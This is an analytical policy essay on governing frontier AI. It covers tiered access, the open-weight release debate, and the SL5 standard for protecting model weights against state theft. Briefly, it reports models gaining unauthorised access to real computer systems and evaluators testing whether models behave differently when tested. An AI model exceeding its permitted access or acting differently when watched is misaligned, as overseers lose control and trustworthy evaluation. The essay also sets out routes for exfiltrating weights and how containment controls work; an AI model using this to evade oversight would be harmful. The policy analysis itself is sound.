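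A common government standard would make these frameworks easier to compare, and the United States has drafted one. NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1, 2025) is a second public draft by the US AI Safety Institute, then part of NIST. "Dual-use" models can be used for good or for serious harm. The guidelines set out voluntary best practices. They cover misuse by people, while the company frameworks also cover models that might act harmfully on their own. Public comment closed in March 2025, and Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk* lists no later step.

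Without a common standard, a company can follow its own procedure carefully and never show that it has reduced risk. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a review on the blog AI Lab Watch, objects that the framework doesn't say how much assurance safeguards must provide and so "isn't much of a commitment". A company can interpret a standard like "sufficiently minimize" as it likes. Anthropic commissions an outside review about once a year, but it covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Anthropic also publishes Risk Reports, which are regular assessments of its models. Its policy automatically requires a full external review of a report only if the report both covers models above the automated-research threshold and leaves out information that outside researchers would need to judge the risk. Otherwise, the policy requires an external review only if the Long-Term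 Benefit Trust requests one, and that review may be private or cover only part of the report.

This criticism is largely correct about current frameworks, but developers could fix much of the problem. They could publish how often hired attackers succeed before and after a safeguard is added, or how long monitors take to notice planted misuse. Anthropic already has one goal of this kind. It wants its own testers to become better at finding jailbreaks than all the participants in its bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders to report them. It must also explain in its Risk Reports how much risk remains after safeguards and why the benefits justify that risk, which gives critics specific claims to dispute.

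### RUSI's matrix for outside evaluators

Independent testers could provide some of the missing evidence, but they need access to the model, which also creates risks. Hurel and colleagues found that developers restrict access because of security concerns, which leaves evaluators without the information they need. To resolve this conflict, they propose a matrix for judging each kind of access separately. They developed it in three online workshops in late 2025, drawing on 39 experts, including some from AI companies. Google, which has a stake in how much outsiders can see, supported the project.

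The report distinguishes three levels of access. With black-box access, an evaluator can only send requests and read the answers. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's internal workings or permission to fine-tune it. White-box access includes the weights, architecture and training data. Deeper access allows better tests, because an evaluator who sees only the answers can misjudge why the model gave them.

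The matrix has eight rows for types of access and eight columns for what could go wrong, including theft, manipulation of the model and stolen passwords. A "high" rating means the access is a primary means of attack and the attack would be significantly harder without it. "Medium" means the access meaningfully helps an attacker, and "low" means it contributes only indirectly.

An evaluator might want to study the calculations inside a model to find out whether it behaves differently when it detects a test. If the developer lets the evaluator see the weights but not change them, RUSI rates the risk of model theft as high, because a dishonest evaluator, or someone who has broken into the evaluator's computer, could copy the weights directly. RUSI rates the risk as medium when the evaluator can only send requests, since a thief would then have to distil the model from its answers.

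RUSI proposes controls for this risk instead of a blanket ban on white-box testing, which would remove the benefits of testing along with the risk. The developer keeps the weights in isolated hardware and provides a workspace that doesn't allow exports. The developer and the evaluator together screen staff, log and review sessions, and limit access to what the evaluation needs. Their contract protects the developer's intellectual property and requires the evaluator to destroy data afterwards.

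In 2023, Meta distributed its LLaMA model to approved researchers without restricting what they could do with the files, and the full model, including its weights, appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. If the researchers had worked in a workspace that blocked exports, they would have had no copy to leak.

The matrix is better at suggesting safeguards than at measuring risk. A rating shows how much a type of access would help an attacker, but not how likely an attack is or how much damage it would do. RUSI also doesn't rate the cells again with the controls in place, so a developer can't read the residual risk from the matrix. Some of the ratings are debatable. Write access to a model's internals gets only a medium rating for theft, even though RUSI lists direct copying of the weights as the danger there as well. RUSI calls the ratings indicative and recommends refining them with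 data from real evaluations.

### Two ways to draw the tiers

Toh and Jain extend the same principle from evaluators to everyone who might use a model, as do Özcan and colleagues. They set different limits on access, and the difference matters most for powerful models with good safeguards.

Toh and Jain propose three tiers. "AI for Learning" covers models of deliberately limited ability, which anyone may download and use anonymously. "AI for Exploration" serves researchers and businesses, with checks that become stricter as models become more capable. "Full-Scale Frontier AI" is for vetted organisations only, and nobody may publish its weights. An independent body would assign each system to a tier based on its capability, its autonomy, its field of use, and its declared purpose and safety record. The system goes into the highest tier that any of these four criteria indicates.

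Tests for dangerous abilities matter most when judging capability at the boundary of the frontier tier. The computing power used in training can move a system to a higher tier but can't justify a lower one. Toh and Jain rate autonomy from 0, for a system that only answers prompts, to 4, for one that can acquire resources or modify its own deployment. A system at level 3 can act for long periods with delegated authority, which pushes it towards the frontier tier even if its other abilities are modest. The model that finds and exploits software flaws by itself would almost certainly be in the frontier tier because of both its capability and its autonomy.

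Özcan and colleagues focus on one decision, whether to publish a model's weights, and would have developers do so only when there is credible evidence that they can effectively mitigate its risks. In principle, a very capable model could pass this test if its safeguards survived determined attempts to remove them. Toh and Jain would still keep its weights private, because in their scheme a good safety record can widen access within a tier but can't move a model to a lower tier than its capability requires.

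Toh and Jain put any system offered for operational use in fields such as aviation or finance in the frontier tier. A modest model that schedules aircraft maintenance could face the same restrictions as one that can attack a power grid, which contradicts their principle that access should be proportional to risk. Özcan and colleagues avoid this problem but demand evidence that is very hard to produce for open weights, since users can alter a model after the tests. Few powerful models will ever qualify if evaluators interpret "credible evidence" strictly, but the test will exclude very little if they interpret it loosely.

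Both proposals also depend on developers accepting the same limits. Özcan and colleagues observe that one company can freely publish, with minimal evaluation, a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. After that, other developers' access tiers offer little protection against the model's capabilities, because anyone those developers turn away can download it.

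## The case for open release and resilience

Supporters of open release start from the fact that a developer's restrictions don't bind its competitors. If a dangerous ability will reach the public whatever one company does, they argue, restriction only delays its spread briefly, and the effort would do more good protecting likely targets such as hospital networks. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) hold a moderate version of this view in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*. They write that limiting the spread of AI becomes less feasible as more developers build advanced systems, and that it blocks beneficial uses along with harmful ones. They therefore want societies to complement access controls with efforts to reduce the harm that a given amount of spread would cause.

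Others object to the controls themselves because they concentrate power. If a handful of companies hold all the most capable models, those companies and the governments that supervise them decide who may use AI and for what. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that export controls and gated releases could have this effect in the United States. Small firms may also have to wait while large ones get early access. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, notes that Anthropic's early-access programme for Mythos began with 50 organisations and heavily favoured large, well-known companies. Other countries are even more exposed. The US restrictions on Mythos and Fable 5 in June 2026 targeted foreign nationals but shut out every user.

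Open weights avoid this problem. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) adds that they let outsiders examine a model directly and let firms adapt it to their own needs. The paper cautions that a developer that publishes weights may still keep its training data secret, and that open models are unlikely to reduce concentration in the markets for chips and computing power.

### Resilience instead of nonproliferation

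The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the fullest version of the argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They use "nonproliferation" for any policy that limits how many people can obtain powerful AI, including licences for developers and bans on open weights. They prefer resilience, which means making society better at preventing, absorbing and recovering from harm.

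The first argument for open release and resilience is that a model usually lacks the context to determine whether a request is harmful. Someone planning a phishing attack collects personal details from social media, writes a persuasive email and uses the passwords that victims give away. A model asked to help with the email can't determine whether it is for marketing or fraud. Making the model refuse all such requests would deny help to honest users, while allowing them would also help attackers. Email filters, browser warnings and staff training work better, and they work whichever model wrote the message. This argument is convincing for phishing but less so for a request to make a virus spread more easily, because that request reveals much more about its purpose.

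Their second reason is that restrictions get harder to enforce. Many organisations share their code and training methods, and better algorithms and cheaper hardware keep lowering the cost of training. Governments would have to monitor more and more data centres to keep the same ability out of reach. A society that relies on keeping a model secret also has little else to protect it if the weights leak. And if most applications depend on the same few models, one flaw can expose all of them, as happened in the 2000s when worms spread through computers running Microsoft Windows.

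Narayanan and Kapoor also object on moral grounds. They hold that a liberal state shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and they think predictions of AI catastrophe are such beliefs. Forecasters have no similar past events from which to calculate the probability of a catastrophe, so their estimates differ by orders of magnitude. The objection therefore applies to managed risk, which depends on such estimates. But Narayanan and Kapoor's own proposal also requires judgements, such as how much damage a stronger power grid would prevent.

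*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, written after Anthropic restricted Mythos, restates the case for resilience. It argues that nonproliferation can gain governments a few months at most, which they should use to strengthen defences. Its main precedent is the fuzzer, a tool that finds flaws in a program by feeding it large numbers of unusual inputs. Fuzzers have been far better than people at this for years and are free to download, yet they became mainly a defensive tool, partly because defenders have deeper access to their own systems. Another precedent is encryption. The US government once restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. It later abandoned those restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

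Kapoor and Narayanan want AI-assisted security testing for schools, hospitals and power grids, rewards for people who report flaws in their systems, and better screening of orders for synthetic biology. They also think testing models before release could help defenders if done well, and that restricting access might help in the short run. They most strongly oppose measures that restrict people because of anticipated harm, burden companies that aren't directly responsible for it, and bypass the normal legislative process.

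### Toner's adaptation buffer

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, accepts more of the case for restriction. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, she agrees that advanced AI could make catastrophic attacks much easier, that some people would attempt them, and that society isn't ready. She disagrees that the only solution is to keep such models out of circulation indefinitely.

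Toner's argument depends on the difference between the frontier and a fixed level of ability. Training the best model costs more every year, so a government can track the frontier by watching a few very large computing clusters. But a terrorist needs only a model good enough for the attack, and the cost of matching a given level of ability falls quickly. She compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb requires less uranium every year, until inspectors have to watch anyone who owns a large plot of land.

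Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model with some dangerous ability costs $500 million to train at first, and that the cost of matching it falls by a factor of four each year. Matching it would cost about $8 million after three years and $0.5 million after five. A rule for training runs above $100 million would cover the first such model but none of those trained two years later. A criminal group with $1 million could train its own after about four and a half years, or get one sooner if a richer developer published a comparable model.

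Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the period between when people can clearly foresee an AI ability and when it is widely available. Governments can lengthen this period by improving forecasting, for instance through trials that measure how much a model helps novices, or by delaying wide availability. Toner supports limited delay and thinks it is valuable that developers keep the most advanced models private for months or years before open equivalents appear.

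The buffer is useful only if people prepare during it. For cyberattacks, Toner suggests helping the operators of critical infrastructure rework their security, building the best new abilities into defensive software before attackers get them, and planning for recovery after a major attack. For biological attacks, she suggests screening orders for synthetic DNA, monitoring outbreaks, stockpiling protective equipment and developing vaccines that work against many viruses. She calls these examples rather than expert recommendations, and she warns that the buffer may be too short or the defences too hard to build. She is pessimistic about society's chances if several dangerous abilities arrive within a few years.

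### Marginal risk as a test

None of this shows whether a particular model is safe to publish. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* offers a test based on marginal risk, with five questions:

1. What is the threat, and who would carry it out with what resources?
2. How large is the risk without the open model?
3. What defences already exist?
4. What would the release add, given that risk and those defences?
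5. How easily could people defend against the addition?

A sixth step is to state the assumptions and uncertainties. The researchers applied the test to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six of them incomplete. They acknowledge that this doesn't show the models were safe, only that the studies hadn't demonstrated an added risk. Whether such a gap should permit or prevent a release depends on who has the burden of proof, which the test doesn't specify.

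Researchers have also found clear evidence of harm when people fine-tune open image models to make sexual images of real people without their consent.

#### A cyber case

Suppose the threat is a criminal group using an open model as capable as Mythos to break into hospitals. Criminals already have fuzzers and free hacking tools, and hospitals already have defences such as software updates and several layers of protection. In 2024 the researchers judged that open models added little risk in finding software flaws, and knew of no evidence that malicious users had used one to automate the task. That finding is now out of date because the models have become much better at finding flaws.

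AISLE's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* provides the main evidence that Mythos would still have added little. AISLE, a company with its own AI system for finding flaws, isolated the code containing vulnerabilities that Anthropic had publicised and gave it to small open-weight models. All eight models tested on the best-known vulnerability, in the FreeBSD operating system, detected it. R Street cites this as evidence that attackers already have models that match Mythos at finding certain flaws.

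But according to *Are Mythos Cyber Capabilities Overstated*, AISLE gave the models detailed context, including which code to examine and hints about what kind of flaw to look for. Finding a flaw in a few selected lines is much easier than finding it in an entire operating system. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos Cyber Capabilities Overhyped* also distinguishes discovering a flaw from developing a working attack that exploits it, and Anthropic claimed that Mythos was a leap forward in both. AISLE's result is therefore weak evidence about what a criminal group could do without a Mythos-class model.

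Estimates of the damage from publishing Mythos are rough and impossible to check. *Monday AI Radar 21* quotes a prediction of hundreds of billions of dollars, with a substantial chance of about $1 trillion. *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance* reports that one researcher later lowered his estimates because defenders would have gone into emergency mode.

The fifth question is more favourable to release, if defenders get a head start. R Street points out that a bank can scan its own source code directly, and that patching a flaw removes it permanently. Lawfare reports that Mozilla and Palo Alto Networks used a private version of Mythos to fix flaws before anyone could exploit them, and suggests that a few weeks might have been enough. On this evidence, publishing such a model after the most important software has been patched would add much less risk than publishing it immediately, though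 a hospital would still be protected only if it installed the patches.

#### A biological case

The threat here is that a small group with basic training uses an open model to make and release a known virus. Much of the necessary information is already online, and in 2024 the researchers cited two studies in which language models didn't make it significantly easier to access than the internet does. Information may not be the main obstacle, because the group would also need materials, equipment and practical laboratory skill. Existing defences include restrictions on dangerous materials, and better screening of DNA orders could strengthen these defences.

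Those studies tested much weaker models. Toner cites OpenAI's later warning that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. A model that can work out why an experiment failed could make up for some of the practical skill a novice lacks. The result of the test also depends on what release is compared with. If the same model is already available through hosted access, publishing its weights adds no biological knowledge but removes the safeguards.

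The added biological risk would also be harder to defend against than the added cyber risk. Lawfare notes that vaccines, stockpiles and resilient infrastructure have long lead times. Vaccinating a country takes much longer than sending a software patch to millions of computers, which a company can do in a day. Modest extra help from an open model could therefore matter more in biology than a larger amount in cybersecurity.

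### The July 2026 letter and Anthropic's answer

In July 2026, US officials were considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models after one of them, Kimi K3, outperformed leading American models on some tests. A group of technology companies responded on 24 July with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared it in his first post on X, according to Fortune (2026). Nvidia's original copy lists 25 signatories, including Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Mistral and Hugging Face. OpenAI had joined by the next day, when Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026) counted 32. By 3 August more than 270 had signed, including Google and Amazon, but not Anthropic. The programmer Simon Willison, in *Open letters about AI development* (2026), read the letter as an attempt to prevent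 a US ban or limits on open-weight models.

The signatories argue that open weights let organisations use advanced AI without training a model from scratch or paying frontier prices for every task. They say open weights also increase competition and free customers from dependence on one supplier. They admit that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they argue that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use, and that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect. They ask the government to expand access to computing power, invest in shared datasets and tools, and avoid "premature restrictions". They also defend distillation as a common technique and want targeted legal measures against its unlawful use.

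The July break-in at Hugging Face illustrates why defenders might need open weights. Safeguards, including those of Fable 5, blocked the company's own investigation, and it used the Chinese open-weight model GLM 5.2 to contain the attack, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta warn against premature restrictions of open-weight models*. This shows that safeguards can hinder defenders at a critical moment, but publishing the weights was not necessarily the only remedy, since vetted access to a less restricted hosted model might also have worked.

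Anthropic replied within days in a statement from Amodei. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open weights and called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He accepted that open weights widen access, give customers more control and strengthen competition for at least some uses. He also agreed that the law should address distillation through targeted measures.

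He rejected two of the signatories' claims, that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thought the opposite at least as likely. His main example was biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon while developing a defence took years.

Amodei opposes a ban on US companies using Chinese open-weight models because it wouldn't address either of his main fears. The first is that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful AI and use it for military dominance or repression. It could do this with a model it trained in secret and never published. The second is that people will misuse powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models themselves will be misaligned. He thinks open weights could increase these risks, but a ban on business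 use wouldn't stop terrorists, who are unlikely to be operating as legitimate American businesses. He proposes tighter controls on chip exports, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

Both sides have commercial interests. Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models, Microsoft and Amazon rent out computers, and Anthropic sells hosted access to closed models. Their stated positions are closer than they appeared in the public argument, since the signatories also favour rigorous evaluation. But the signatories want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms", while Amodei wants tests before release. Mandatory testing would presumably have to block some open releases, or it would achieve little. Amodei also concedes that testing would have to be global to work, which would require China's cooperation.

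### Irreversible releases and slow defences

Waiting for demonstrated harm before acting works badly for open weights, because thousands of people may have downloaded the file by the time the evidence appears. Özcan and colleagues warn that the absence of catastrophic misuse so far isn't evidence of safety. Narayanan and Kapoor advise governments to promote open releases cautiously and be ready to change course. However, a new policy would only affect later releases, because a government can't recall weights that people have already downloaded.

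Supporters of open release can reply that failed restrictions are irreversible too. If thieves publish a model's weights, society must face the consequences, possibly with weaker defences because it relied on secrecy. Supporters can also point to past false alarms. In Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, Nathan Lambert, who defends open models, recalls that many people expected disinformation to make open release unacceptable somewhere between GPT-2 and GPT-4. But he concedes that cyber abuse might make publishing models above some level of ability "morally grey".

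Small marginal risks can also add up. Suppose each new open model raises the yearly damage from attacks by 10% over the level just before its release. Each release might look acceptable by itself, but after ten releases the damage is 2.6 times the original, and after twenty it is 6.7 times. A developer can avoid overlooking this growth by measuring every release against one fixed starting point, and the 2024 framework allows baselines other than the present. Better defences can offset the increase. If they reduce damage by 10% between releases, it stays roughly level, since 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99. If they reduce it by only 5%, damage still grows by more than half over ten releases.

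The case for open release therefore depends heavily on how quickly defences improve, and they improve slowly at some of the most important targets. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are poorly defended and will be at real risk, and that the US government has done little about it. Resilience requires legislation, funding and cooperation between many agencies, while a president can restrict a few companies by order. Comparing well-funded resilience with badly enforced restrictions would make their proposal look better than it is likely to be in practice.

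They answer that relying on restrictions would be worse, because a single breakthrough that makes training cheaper could defeat the restrictions and leave society exposed. The Stimson Center adds that focusing on keeping models from bad actors can divert money and attention from improving cyber infrastructure. Both points are good reasons to start strengthening defences now, but neither requires publishing a dangerous model before those defences are ready.

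Resilience also offers less protection if the danger is an AI system that escapes human control. Toner excludes this danger from her argument because people have often adapted to new weapons but have never had to adapt to machines more capable than themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor consider the danger speculative and expect many of the same defences to help, but they acknowledge that promoting open models could make a superintelligent system harder to control if one ever existed.

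## Can a model's weights be kept from a state?

Current best practice at leading AI developers doesn't reach SL5, the highest level on RAND's security scale, according to the SL5 Task Force. A state that made stealing a model a top priority would therefore have a good chance of succeeding today. Much stronger protection looks possible by about 2028, but mainly for models that a developer keeps for its own use, and it would slow research considerably.

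### Routes that software security leaves open

RAND (2024) lists 38 attack routes in nine categories. It included a route if it found evidence that attackers had already used it, if most of the experts who commented thought it likely to emerge, or, for a few routes, if several experts vouched for cases that aren't public. The last column of the table is a rough judgement, not one of RAND's ratings.

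| Category | What the attacker does | How much software security helps |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised code | Exploits software flaws to run programs on the developer's machines | A lot, except against flaws that only the attacker knows |
| Stolen credentials | Logs in as somebody else | A lot |
| Weak access controls | Defeats the encryption or login system itself | A lot |
| Bypassed security | Finds a badly configured machine or a forgotten copy | A lot, if the developer applies it everywhere |
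| AI-specific attacks | Exploits AI software, or imitates the model from its answers | Somewhat |
| Hard-to-reach data and networks | Taps cables or picks up signals that equipment gives off | A little |
| Physical access | Reaches the machines in person | A little |
| Suppliers | Compromises a product or company that the developer relies on | Somewhat |
| People | Bribes, threatens or plants an employee | Somewhat, by limiting what one person can reach |

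The first category covers very different attackers. Hogan Lovells' *Picking AI's Brain*, a law firm's summary of the study, lists under it both flaws that already have a patch and "zero-days", which the software's makers don't yet know about. A careful developer can install a patch within days but can only limit the damage from a zero-day.

Insiders, suppliers and physical access remain a problem even when the software is excellent. An employee with permission to handle the weights doesn't need to break in. A flaw planted in a chip at the factory operates beneath the software that ought to detect it. These routes suit states, which have intelligence services and legal power over companies on their territory, and can wait years.

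The best-known leaks of model weights so far didn't require a state's involvement. RAND counted at least one and arguably two irreversible leaks of models that were among the most capable of their time, citing LLaMA and a model from the French company Mistral.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledged that models themselves have also become a source of breaches, after several of the company's models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems.

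A developer has two advantages in protecting weights. Weights are very large, so copying them takes time and creates traffic that the developer can notice. Many people need to use a model, but very few need to read the whole file, so most can work through software that makes the weights hard to copy. RAND considered weights easier to protect than a model's architecture because an engineer can remember an architecture but not a trillion numbers.

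### The SL5 Standard

The most detailed plan for using these advantages against a state is *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a March 2026 draft written on behalf of the SL5 Task Force. The task force's technical group of about 100 people includes engineers from leading AI developers, government security specialists and data centre companies. OpenAI's head of security and Anthropic's deputy head of security contributed, though according to the draft this doesn't mean they endorse all of it. The draft supplements SP 800-53, NIST's general catalogue of security controls, so it contains mostly the requirements that SL5 would add.

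The design has two zones. The outer zone, the SL5 Network, has no connection to the outside world but can link several offices and data centres. It contains Weight Enclaves, which hold the models that need SL5 protection and the few systems that must work directly with their weights. The draft's ten families of controls fall roughly into five areas.

| Area | Families of controls | Main requirements |
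|---|---|---|
| Network | System and communications protection | No outside connections, a hardware limit on data leaving each enclave, and two encryption devices from different makers on every link between sites |
| Buildings | Physical and environmental protection | Rooms that meet US intelligence standards, with interlocking doors and shielding against stray signals |
| Machines | Configuration management; identification and authentication; system and information integrity | Approved code only, and chips that can prove their identity and shut out the computers around them |
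| People | Programme management; personnel security | Five levels of vetting and monitoring, and a team that looks for insider threats |
| Supplies and data | Access control; system and services acquisition; supply chain risk management | Inspected parts, vetted suppliers, and quarantine for all data from outside |

Some of these requirements go far beyond normal commercial practice. For instance, racks that hold the most sensitive models have to weaken the radio signals their machines emit by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power, because a spy outside might otherwise learn something from them.

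This first version concentrates on facilities, hardware and staffing because they take longest. The Task Force wants developers to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029. It allows six months for activation, so anything that takes longer has to be ready beforehand. A developer can't easily add shielding to a finished building. Chip makers have to include security features before they send a chip's final design to the factory, so a developer that asks for them afterwards has to wait for a later chip. Vetting staff and setting up an insider-threat programme also take time. Software rules are quicker to change, and the draft leaves many of them to later versions.

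The target date may still be too late, because the Task Force warns that companies could automate AI research before then. The standard is mainly for a company close to automating AI research. Thiergart and colleagues cite OpenAI's expectation of automated researchers by 2028 and Amodei's January 2026 estimate that AI might be only one or two years from building its successor by itself.

The standard also covers only internal use. The SL5 Network has no public connections, so a developer couldn't sell access to a model running inside it. Thiergart and colleagues expect this to matter less as more of a model's value comes from doing research for its own developer. But a developer that also wants to sell access would have to put a second copy of the weights on less secure servers, and a thief would target that copy.

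### What three of the controls stop and slow

#### The limit on outgoing data

Each Weight Enclave has a hardware limit on outgoing data, as at SL4, in case a spy gets past every other defence undetected. The draft leaves each developer to set the limit, because it depends on the model's size and the expected attacker.

Suppose a model's weights fill 2 terabytes and 1,000 copies of it are doing research inside the enclave. If each copy writes 50 tokens (fragments of words) a second, at about 4 bytes per token, together they produce 200 kilobytes a second. A limit set at that rate would let a thief who had the whole channel remove the weights in about 116 days. If 90% of the text is intermediate reasoning, and the developer strips it out before the answers leave, the limit can drop to 20 kilobytes a second and the theft would take more than three years.

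A thief could shorten both times by taking a compressed copy, though it would lose some quality. A copy a quarter of the size would take 29 days at the higher limit and about nine and a half months at the lower one. But using the whole channel would block legitimate answers, and staff would notice. A thief who used only a tenth of the channel to stay hidden would need ten times as long.

Limiting data transfer slows research because people outside the enclave see less. Removing a model's intermediate reasoning from its output saves transfer capacity, but that reasoning can help researchers understand why the model reached an answer, so they would have to examine it inside the enclave. The limit also makes it difficult to train one model across several sites, since each enclave must be in a single building and large transfers must travel on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues say such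 training may prove infeasible. Their only suggestion, which they call speculative, is to carry drives between sites every day to keep the copies synchronized.

This approach depends on weights being much larger than the answers researchers need. If models shrink, or if automated research produces far more output, the developer will have to raise the limit or find another defence.

#### Approved code only

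Machines in an enclave run only code that the developer has tested and signed with a cryptographic mark, which lets the machines detect any later change to the code. This prevents a spy who has taken over an employee's computer from sending in a program to copy the weights.

It also prevents researchers from working interactively, changing a line of code and immediately seeing what happens. A researcher who studies a model's inner workings might try 20 small variations in an afternoon. If testing and signing take half a day each time, and each variation depends on the previous result, the same work takes two weeks.

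To keep other research fast, the draft lets AI models run experiments in the outer zone without a full human review of the code, provided the experiments stay on confined machines with few privileges. A powerful model could also write a plan inside the enclave for weaker models to carry out outside it. This should help with testing new training methods on small models, but much less with fine-tuning or interpretability (the study of how a model works internally), because both need the weights. The control may therefore slow some safety research more than it slows research that makes models more capable.

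Signing doesn't block this route completely, because an attacker might leak data by combining several approved operations that are each harmless alone. Current chips have no mechanism to prevent that.

#### Two people in the room

Only staff with the highest of the five clearances may enter the secure areas without an escort, and two authorised people must be present at all times. This stops a bribed technician from working alone on a machine. Two dishonest employees could still cooperate, but the developer can make this harder by rotating the pairs, as NIST suggests for decisions that need two people's approval.

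The rule affects researchers as well as technicians, because every workstation on the SL5 Network has to be in a secure area. Keeping two people at one site around the clock takes 336 hours of work a week, or at least nine full-time employees, not counting cover for holidays. The developer also needs cleared staff to escort everyone else, so repairs to a failed chip have to wait until an escort is free.

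### Gaps in the draft

A developer can't reach SL5 just by spending money, because some of what the draft requires isn't for sale. The draft calls for chips that protect a model even if an attacker controls the computer around them or has physical possession of the hardware. Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely partly on the computer's main processor for this protection, and makers of commercial chips don't claim that it withstands physical attacks. A 2024 research design called Ascend-CC shows that a chip can protect its own memory without relying on the main processor, so it seems chip makers could solve this problem in a few years if their customers insisted.

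Vetting is harder to fix. A private company can have applicants complete a form modelled on the one for US security clearances, interview their references and check sources it may lawfully use, but it can't search intelligence files. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private vetting is enough for SL5 and suggest that developers may need classified contracts or new laws. Privacy laws in California and Illinois might also limit how closely a company can monitor its staff.

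Screening outside data needs a scientific breakthrough. A state could plant text on the internet that corrupts a model trained on it, and according to the draft, the best available detectors can't reliably stop a sophisticated attacker. This matters more for sabotage than for theft, so a developer might be able to keep its weights secret some years before it could be confident that nobody had tampered with the model.

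Outsiders also couldn't easily tell whether a developer had reached SL5. Under the draft, the company's own chief security officer or site security manager certifies its facilities, and Thiergart and colleagues ask whether this gives meaningful assurance compared with government approval. Self-certification probably doesn't give that assurance for a standard meant to protect the public from a developer's mistakes.

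### What developers promise now

Developers promise much less than SL5 in their published policies. Google DeepMind's security standard for misuse risks doesn't cover attacks by states, and Anthropic recommends SL4 for its most dangerous models but doesn't firmly commit to it. OpenAI bases its thresholds on what a model can do and doesn't specify in them which attackers the model's security should stop.

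Developers also depend on the companies that own the machines their models run on. Critics and defenders of Anthropic have argued over whether it would be meeting its security commitments if a senior executive at a cloud provider, such as Amazon, decided to steal a copy of Claude.

The critics say that Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* promised protection against this kind of theft and that the company doesn't provide it. They object to the broken promise, and don't argue that the defences are too weak for the danger. An executive with access to a server could copy the weights while the model is running. According to the critics, ordinary cloud data centres can't prevent this, because the people who run the building control the hardware. The critics accept that special sites for top-secret government work might prevent it, but they understand that Claude also runs in ordinary data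 centres.

Defenders ask the critics to specify which kinds of attack they expect, and why the existing technical security would fail even when combined with compensating controls (measures that make up for a missing control). They also say cloud providers already design data centres to reduce the risk from insiders.

The critics have the better technical argument. If commercial chips can't be relied on to resist physical attacks, guards and internal rules have to stop the executive, who may have the authority to change those rules. It is less clear that Anthropic broke its promise, because that depends on whether the executive counts as a corporate spy or a trusted insider, and because Anthropic now presents much of its security standard as a recommendation to the whole industry. The SL5 Standard would largely remove the weakness by requiring chips whose secrets the surrounding computer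 can't read and by treating a vendor's staff as visitors who need an escort.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic has decided that its own security isn't good enough for its next model. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay dated 30 November, Amodei (2026) accepts that nobody can reduce the risks of AI to zero but argues that developers can make them very small. Anthropic put off pretraining until January to reach "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time" (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Alignment means making a model behave as its developers intend. Amodei wrote that no security incident, or credible concern about one, had caused the delay.

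Mathur reports that the company has set up highly restricted computing clusters for training and running its most sensitive models, and that it plans to move more of its research into similar environments. Because the clusters handle training as well as use, they could protect a model from the start, which the pilot sites in Nevo's plan wouldn't do. The company is also replacing outside software with its own, which reduces its dependence on suppliers, and moving more than 100 additional employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards.

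Anthropic also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. This number is hard to interpret without knowing how many an attacker could have used. Amodei says it is representative of what AI tools are finding across the industry. If so, other developers probably have thousands of similar flaws, and a state with comparable tools can look for them too. Fixing them is valuable but does little to prevent bribery or physical access.

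Anthropic can't get from ordinary commercial security to SL5 by January, because six weeks is long enough to fix software and reassign staff but not to build a shielded facility or design a new chip. The gap may also widen. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report published by WPXI, mentions a METR estimate that Anthropic is improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that pace, a facility that takes three years to build will open several model generations after the model that made it seem necessary.

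Some readers doubted that the delay was real. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had finished pretraining other models and would have used the time and computing power for later stages of training anyway. Another replied that someone inside the company would expose such a trick. Outsiders can't tell from the announcement whether the delay was real, but embedded evaluators might be able to. Johnson reports that Anthropic has given several outside organisations, including METR, "employee-like access".

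In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi says he thinks Amodei asserts, without really arguing, that careful work can reduce the risks of AI to an acceptable level. He considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate". His objection is about AI risk in general, but it also applies to weight security, because a developer can improve its security a great deal and still be unable to stop a state.

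### When the know-how leaks instead

A state that can't steal a model may be able to steal the methods for making one, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call "algorithmic insights". In their July 2026 study for RAND, they found 44 attack routes and concluded that insights are much harder to contain than weights. A developer can keep weights on a few guarded servers, but insights are spread across code, documents, chat messages and the memories of everyone who works with them.

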